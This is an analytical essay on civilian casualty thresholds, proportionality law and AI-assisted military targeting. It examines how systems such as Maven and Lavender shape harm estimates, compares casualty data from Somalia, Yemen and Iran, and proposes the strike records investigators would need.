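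The daily limit of 500 expected deaths was the only reported limit on the combined harm from separate strikes. Twenty-five strikes with 20 expected deaths each would have reached it. But no one has reported a daily military advantage to compare with the 500 deaths, so the limit capped harm without assessing the proportionality of the day's operations. After the leadership withdrew the daily limit, the limit per strike did not cap the total.

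### Whether the number replaces the judgement

Dorsey, a legal scholar, regards casualty thresholds as part of a long trend towards quantifying war. In Vietnam, American officials tried to measure control of the countryside with the Hamlet Evaluation System, which scored villages on matters such as the presence of enemy fighters. The scores looked precise but were based on subjective reports and manipulated data. The underlying mistake is to focus on what can be measured and come to treat the rest as unimportant. Critics named it after Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense.

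She argues that a threshold does the same to proportionality. The law requires a commander to judge each attack in its circumstances, but a threshold sets a tolerable amount of civilian harm in advance. Strikes come to seem acceptable simply because they fall below it. Officers may also start to regard the people in the estimate as data points, which makes their deaths easier to accept.

She thinks AI speeds this up because it can produce harm estimates and target lists faster than anyone can question them. It presents these outputs as optimised solutions, and time pressure may lead staff to skip the checks. Commanders may also lose the ability to make the judgement if they rarely do it themselves. She worries that an early estimate will anchor everything that follows, although Statman and colleagues' experiment with an anchor was inconclusive for officers.

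The story of Mullah Omar supports her argument more than any of the statistics do. The lawyer objected that nobody knew who the four men were. A limit of six civilian casualties would have allowed the commander to fire without finding out who they were, because the strike would have been within the limit even if all four were civilians.

Still, Dorsey describes a threshold as letting a strike proceed without further steps to ensure that it is legal, but under the American instruction, a commander whose estimate fell below the threshold still had to judge whether the harm was excessive. Her description fits what the Israeli officer told +972 much better. The same threshold can limit an officer's authority or serve as standing permission to strike, and it may not be clear from the written rule how it is used in practice.

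Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that thresholds force planners to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, made a related point about air forces, whose officers rarely meet the people they endanger. He said there was strong evidence that lower thresholds led to less civilian harm. That is plausible, but a low threshold usually comes with other restrictions and a slower campaign, so it is hard to tell how much the threshold itself reduces harm.

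A threshold can also restrain a subordinate who would otherwise approve the strike alone. Dorsey's argument is weakest on this point, because abolishing the threshold doesn't guarantee careful judgement and may leave a tired major to make a careless decision with no superior to consult. David Deptula, a retired general, objects to very low thresholds rather than to thresholds in general. He argues that a threshold of zero goes far beyond what the law requires and can prolong a war, giving a group like the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

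The third benefit is a record of each decision. If staff write down the estimate, the threshold and who approved the strike, an investigator can later compare the estimate with the actual death toll and ask why a commander exceeded the threshold. This helps only if somebody makes the comparison, which Garlasco says rarely happened.

A casualty threshold refers a strike to higher command only when the estimate of civilian casualties is high enough, so no threshold helps if the estimate misses civilians who are present. In March 2017, an American general in Iraq approved a 500-pound bomb against two snipers in a building in western Mosul. The bomb set off explosives that the Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. The general hadn't known they were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would not have approved the strike if he had.

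### When a learned system supplies the estimate

A system that supplies the harm estimate also influences who approves the strike. Suppose that strikes estimated to kill more than 20 civilians need higher approval, and that staff plan 100 strikes, each with a true expected toll of 24 civilian deaths. All 100 should go to the higher commander. But if the system's estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of five deaths, about 21 of the strikes will be estimated at 20 deaths or fewer and won't be sent up for approval.

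If the system also underestimates by a fifth, its average estimate for these strikes is 19.2. The error is fewer than five deaths per strike, but about 56 of the 100 strikes now fall below the threshold. The higher commander may notice an estimate that is too high, because that strike comes up for review, but can't correct one so low that the strike is never reviewed.

Speed makes this worse. Software lets staff test ten versions of a strike in a minute, with different fuses, headings and times of day. When one version really would kill fewer people, choosing it is the precaution that the law requires. But suppose all ten would kill 24, and the estimates differ only through independent errors. If each estimate has a 21 per cent chance of coming out at 20 or below, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.79¹⁰, or about 91 per cent. Staff can therefore meet a threshold of 20 without cheating,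 simply by picking the version with the lowest estimate.

Averages can mislead in the same way without any machine learning. The sources for +972 described a program that estimated how many people were in a house in Gaza from the number who had lived there before the war and the share of the neighbourhood's residents thought to have left. If half had left, a building with 36 residents counted as 18, which is under a limit of 20. But families tend to leave together, so many such buildings would be nearly empty and others nearly full. An estimate of 18 could therefore be accurate on average across the neighbourhood but wrong for almost every building. The officer could find out whether a particular building was nearly empty or nearly full only by having someone look.

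Lavender adds a second threshold, the rating above which a person becomes a target. Lowering it puts more men on the target list and removes them from the civilian count. The magazine's sources said the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. A strike that kills a wrongly listed man gains no military advantage from his death and kills one more civilian than estimated, and the estimate may still be below the limit of 20.

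Higher command can partly protect itself by comparing the threshold with a cautious estimate instead of the best estimate. With errors of the size above and no overall bias, sending up every strike with an estimate over about 13.6 would catch about 98 of the 100 strikes. It would also send up many strikes whose true figure is below 20, and a headquarters with hundreds of files may begin to approve them as quickly as Austin is said to have done. Reviewing a random sample of the strikes below the line would take less work and, if someone also counted the actual deaths, would show whether the estimates were drifting.

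### When a learned system supplies the threshold

Letting a system set the threshold itself would be a larger step, because no later event can show that 20 was the correct number.

Engineers would probably fit such a system to past approvals, for instance by finding the level of harm at which higher commanders began to refuse requests for each kind of target. If the system were fitted to Gersten's calls to Austin, as Gersten remembers them, the data would contain no refusals and so no basis for setting a limit. A minister who sets a limit of 20 can be asked to defend it in parliament or in court, but if a model derives the limit from old decisions, each commander can say that it was already in place.

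## Civilian harm in campaigns with AI-assisted targeting

American forces have used learned systems to help find targets since 2017, so outside groups can compare how many civilians US strikes killed before and after that year. The first came from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained software to recognise people and vehicles in drone video. Google was the programme's first partner but left in 2018 after protests, and the software company Palantir replaced it.

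### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the programme. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, compared the two years before that date with the two years after. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

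| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, since 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people at the earlier rate of deaths per strike. A rise in that rate accounts for the other 19.

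*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), The Intercept's version of the investigation, concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven increased harm either. About nine of the earlier strikes and a little over 30 of the later ones reportedly harmed civilians, and chance alone could easily produce the difference between the two rates. The comparison was also too small to reveal most benefits. Even if Maven had halved the share of strikes that harmed civilians, there would have been only about a three-in-ten chance of a statistically significant result.

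Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened the rules for strikes, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) adds that the 2017 changes moved the authority to approve strikes from the White House to lower levels of command. Looser rules may also have changed the kinds of target that American forces attacked. Airwars' totals can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of moving the decision down the chain of command.

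Dividing deaths by strikes doesn't isolate Maven's effect. One of Maven's purposes was to find more targets, so it may have led to some of the 89 extra strikes, and a rate per strike leaves out any deaths it caused that way. Using total deaths instead would attribute to Maven deaths from strikes that happened only because the rules were looser.

The choice of Somalia may also have affected the results. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. If the Pentagon tried new software where it thought mistakes would have the least serious consequences for it, its forces may have been less careful there for reasons besides the software.

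Bot Mutiny also reports, from Manson's book, that the first Maven models' detection accuracy was below 30 per cent, and at times below 10 per cent, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. They may have done better in Somalia, because Maven's developers first trained them on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. But even perfect detection would have affected the proportionality test only indirectly.

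### Who counts the dead

The comparison also depends on whose casualty count is used. In 2020, Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs American operations in Somalia, maintained that hundreds of air strikes and raids over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. The Intercept (2020) obtained internal documents in which AFRICOM had tracked reports of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019 alone. By AFRICOM's public count, almost no civilians died in either of Shabibi's two periods. AFRICOM has since revised some of its findings.

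Monitors can't always tell who killed the people they count. In November 2025, American aircraft bombed the area around Jamaame in southern Somalia while Somali forces fought on the ground. Airwars lists at least 21 civilians killed, but its sources disagree about whether American bombs, American-trained Somali troops or clan militias killed them. According to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*, AFRICOM reviewed reports of 10 to 12 deaths and found that the evidence did not make American responsibility more likely than not. AFRICOM didn't say whether it had interviewed any survivors. Monitors who leave out every disputed death will produce a low count, but including them all may blame aircraft for deaths caused by ground fighting.

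### Two campaigns in Yemen

The United States bombed the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, in two campaigns. The first, a joint operation with Britain under President Biden, ran from January 2024 to January 2025. The second, Operation Rough Rider, lasted 53 days in the spring of 2025, under President Trump. In a simple comparison, the first campaign caused 21 civilian deaths in 931 strikes and the second at least 238 in 339, so deaths per strike rose about thirtyfold, from 0.02 to 0.70.

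The rise is much smaller when both campaigns are measured in the same unit. The Yemen Data Project, the source of the 238 deaths and 339 strikes, says the whole earlier campaign had fewer than 339 strikes. By that count, the earlier campaign's 21 deaths would mean at least 0.06 per strike, so the rate rose at most about elevenfold. The figure of about 930 matches one that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) takes from a report by the Costs of War project and the Yemeni group Mwatana, and it seems to be a count of something smaller than strikes, perhaps individual targets or weapons.

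Airwars' own figures give a similar result. Its *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) counts at least 224 civilians killed in at least 30 incidents during Rough Rider, and puts the campaign at more than 1,000 strikes. If those strikes are comparable with the earlier 931, civilian deaths per strike rose about tenfold. The earlier toll of 21 is best treated as provisional, and it is so small that ten missed deaths would cut either ratio by about a third.

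Other counts of deaths in Rough Rider differ too. According to Yeni Yemen's *International Report*, the conflict-data group ACLED counted 461 strikes and 131 civilian deaths. Common Dreams gives Mwatana's estimate of 208 deaths and the Pentagon's figure of 153.

| Count of Rough Rider | Strikes | Civilians killed | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen Data Project | 339 | At least 238 | 0.70 |
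| ACLED | 461 | 131 | 0.28 |
| Airwars | More than 1,000 | At least 224 | About 0.2 |
| Mwatana | No full count | 208 | – |
| Pentagon | Not given | 153 | – |

The estimates vary partly because the methods differ. Airwars works mainly from open sources, such as local news and social media, while Mwatana's team visited several of the sites and conducted 59 interviews, according to the Costs of War Project. The 153 deaths counted by the Pentagon all come from three incidents, which killed five, 80 and 68 people. Responsible Statecraft reports that 15 of the Pentagon's assessments for Yemen in 2025 were still pending.

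Those three incidents also show how much an average can depend on a few decisions. The 80 people, most of them port staff, died in attacks on the port of Ras Isa, and the 68 died in an attack on a centre that held migrants. Without the deaths at these two sites, the Yemen Data Project's toll would be about 90, or fewer than 0.3 deaths per strike. Explaining the high rate in 2025 therefore mainly requires explaining why American forces bombed a working port and a detention centre.

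Software alone is unlikely to explain the higher death rate. Maven had been in American service for years before either campaign, so this isn't a comparison of bombing with and without AI. The casualty counts also don't show which strikes used it. The government, the aims and the targets all changed between the two campaigns. The Guardian reports that Airwars saw the higher death rate as a sign of a change in American policy.

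None of these counts includes the military advantage. Yeni Yemen credits the bombing with forcing the Houthis to stop their attacks in the Red Sea, while The Philadelphia Inquirer describes Trump as frustrated by the lack of progress. If the first account is right, the campaign gained much more for the same number of dead. Neither account covers what commanders expected before each attack.

### Maven in the war with Iran

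By the time the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven had grown from a tool for watching drone video into a planning system. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence on one display. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the version used in the war ran Claude, Anthropic's language model, and helped generate and prioritise targets. These accounts do not distinguish Claude's role from that of the rest of the system.

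Nobody has reported that Maven or Claude judged whether civilian harm would be excessive. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, said that the AI systems helped staff process vast amounts of information quickly and that people made the final decisions about what to attack and when. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

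American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, which War on the Rocks converts to about 86 seconds per targeting decision. That figure assumes one team dealt with the targets one after another, starting when the war did. If 50 teams had shared the work, each would have had 72 minutes per target, and staff had probably prepared many of the fixed targets weeks or years earlier. The pace therefore doesn't show how long anyone looked at a particular building. But at that pace, staff could do very little checking once the bombing had started, so they had to complete most of it before the first day.

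Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, worries more about the total harm. Like Lubell and Cohen, she fears that individually lawful strikes can together kill thousands of people, and faster target production makes that concern more urgent. The United States and Israel claimed 4,000 targets in the first four days of their campaign, more than in the first six months of the bombing of the Islamic State.

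### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Pentagon's internal investigation put the number of children killed at 123, and a United Nations fact-finding mission said the strike killed more than 150 people in all.

The Pentagon has not published its investigation. The public knows about it from officials who spoke to Bloomberg, whose account is summarised in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* and by other outlets. The school's land had once belonged to an Iranian military compound, and the main American database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. By 2017, satellite images showed that walls divided the school from the compound and that the two had separate entrances. By 2018, they showed a football pitch, brightly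 painted walls and markings for children's games.

An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that staff reviewed the building again in later years without correcting the entry.

The officials also blamed the reduced time for checking targets in 2026, a result of Trump's order for an overwhelming first assault, and the Pentagon's earlier cuts to the staff who worked on protecting civilians. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some personnel at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir answered that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence showed its software was at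 fault.

Both statements can be true. Software that accurately displays a wrong entry hasn't malfunctioned, but staff who assume it has checked the entry are still making a serious mistake. Their mistake resembles that of the aircrew and the operational staff who each expect the other to have checked the houses, except that at Minab the staff apparently left the check to a program. The experiments with drone images didn't test this form of automation bias. Holbrook's students accepted a robot's stated opinion, whereas the Central Command staff seem to have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound.

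The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in two strikes, one at Minab and one at Lamerd that killed 22 people. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that the United States denies this. Indiscriminate attacks also include disproportionate ones, so the term doesn't show which rule the attackers broke at Minab.

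### Mistaken targets and mistaken weighing

On the facts officials have described, the building in Minab was misidentified. Staff who believed it was a Revolutionary Guard facility would have had no reason to count schoolchildren in the harm estimate. A careful commander could then have correctly weighed that estimate against the expected military advantage and still approved the strike. Connecting two databases might have saved everyone in the building, but better judgement about whether the expected harm was excessive would not have prevented the deaths.

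The attack on Ras Isa is harder to classify. American planners presumably knew that it was a port. They may have expected few workers to be there, or they may have expected about 80 deaths and decided that hitting the port justified them. The Pentagon's acceptance of the death toll doesn't show which they expected.

| What the file contains | Where the problem lay |
|---|---|
| "Barracks, no civilians present" | Identification of the target |
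| "Port, five civilian deaths expected" | The harm estimate |
| "Eighty deaths expected; enemy fuel supply stops for a month", when reserves would obviously have lasted a year | The advantage estimate |
| "Eighty deaths expected; fuel supply falls slightly for a day" | The excessiveness judgement |

Each of the four strikes would appear in a casualty database as 80 civilians killed. For the first three, investigators would also have to ask whether the mistake was reasonable. The fourth would be hard to defend even if both forecasts were perfectly accurate.

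The software's role in a misidentification can be unclear. In 2019, during the American raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He later told NPR that they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

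If Barakat is right, the software detected a real vehicle, which would count as a success in a test of Maven's accuracy at detecting vehicles. The mistake was treating the people in it as a threat, and Shabibi's account doesn't establish whether Maven contributed to that conclusion.

### The case for greater precision

Supporters of these systems argue that a commander who sees more of the evidence will make fewer mistakes. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" and left American forces better prepared to win wars in a "precise" manner. The argument is plausible, because software that searches hours of video might find a family that a tired analyst missed, and software that compares weapons quickly might identify a smaller bomb that would be sufficient.

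Minab provides some support for it. After the attack, Palantir built tools to recheck the underlying intelligence and flag facts that would disqualify a target. Such a tool could have found the analyst's 2019 note if it had searched both databases in February. The War on the Rocks article goes further and proposes a second AI system that would constantly look for legal, ethical and strategic objections to each recommended target, though it acknowledges that checking a machine's reasoning may use up the time the machine saved.

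Supporters of AI-assisted targeting have offered little public data on civilian harm. Palantir's published reply contains no error rates, and early Maven reportedly had poor accuracy in unfamiliar terrain. Newer versions are presumably much better at recognising objects, but that doesn't show whether commanders used the improvement to spare civilians or to attack more targets.

Total deaths can rise even when individual strikes become more precise. In Somalia the number of strikes rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, so deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 per cent to keep the total at 25 deaths. A higher total is not necessarily excessive, because the extra strikes may have brought extra military advantage, but judging this requires evidence of that advantage, which casualty counts don't provide.

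Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation, based on Airwars' data, of 884 American and coalition operations that killed or injured at least 3,336 civilians between 2007 and May 2025. Nour Kelzi, a legal researcher, told the investigators that such figures can't prove by themselves that the attacks were unlawful, but that they could point to indiscriminate or disproportionate attacks when combined with the intelligence behind the strikes, the weapons used and the precautions taken. By the same reasoning, low figures can't prove that a campaign was lawful, because a strike that kills one civilian for no military gain is disproportionate but barely changes the average.

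### What investigators would need

To find out how software affects proportionality, investigators would need a file for each strike that the staff completed before the weapon was released and could not alter afterwards. It would contain:

- the harm estimate, with its uncertainty and the data behind it
- the advantage estimate, with the name of the headquarters that supplied it
- the software's original output and version, including any ranking or warning
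- every change that people made to that output, and how long they spent on it
- the final decision, the reasons for it and the level of command that made it
- the civilian harm that an independent team later found, on the ground where possible.

Records must keep the software's forecast separate from the staff's changes to it. Suppose a system forecasts 100 deaths for 40 strikes on an enemy corps's supplies, the staff raise the total to 120, and 171 people die. The staff's changes reduced the error, but only from 71 deaths to 51. If the file contained only the final figure of 120, an investigator would overestimate the system's accuracy and miss the staff's correction.

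Grouping the files by operation would reveal other mistakes, such as the same advantage counted 40 times, many forecasts based on one outdated map, or a total that nobody compared with the aim of the whole operation.

The files should include strikes that the staff considered and rejected. Otherwise investigators would miss the lives saved when a system leads commanders to cancel dangerous strikes, as well as the good targets it wrongly rules out. Investigators would also need comparable operations without the software. The best opportunity is when an armed force introduces a system in one command several months before another, provided that the rules of engagement stay the same in both. Even then, if one strike in seven harms civilians, they would need roughly 290 strikes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that a system halves that rate.

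Much of this information may not exist in a usable form. According to Hehir, when journalists and others pressed the American government about strikes in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used. Armed forces also have good reasons to keep intelligence and weapons data secret, but they could show the files to an inspector or a congressional committee without publishing them. Congress already requires an annual report on civilian casualties, and it could require each entry to include the number of deaths the staff had expected.
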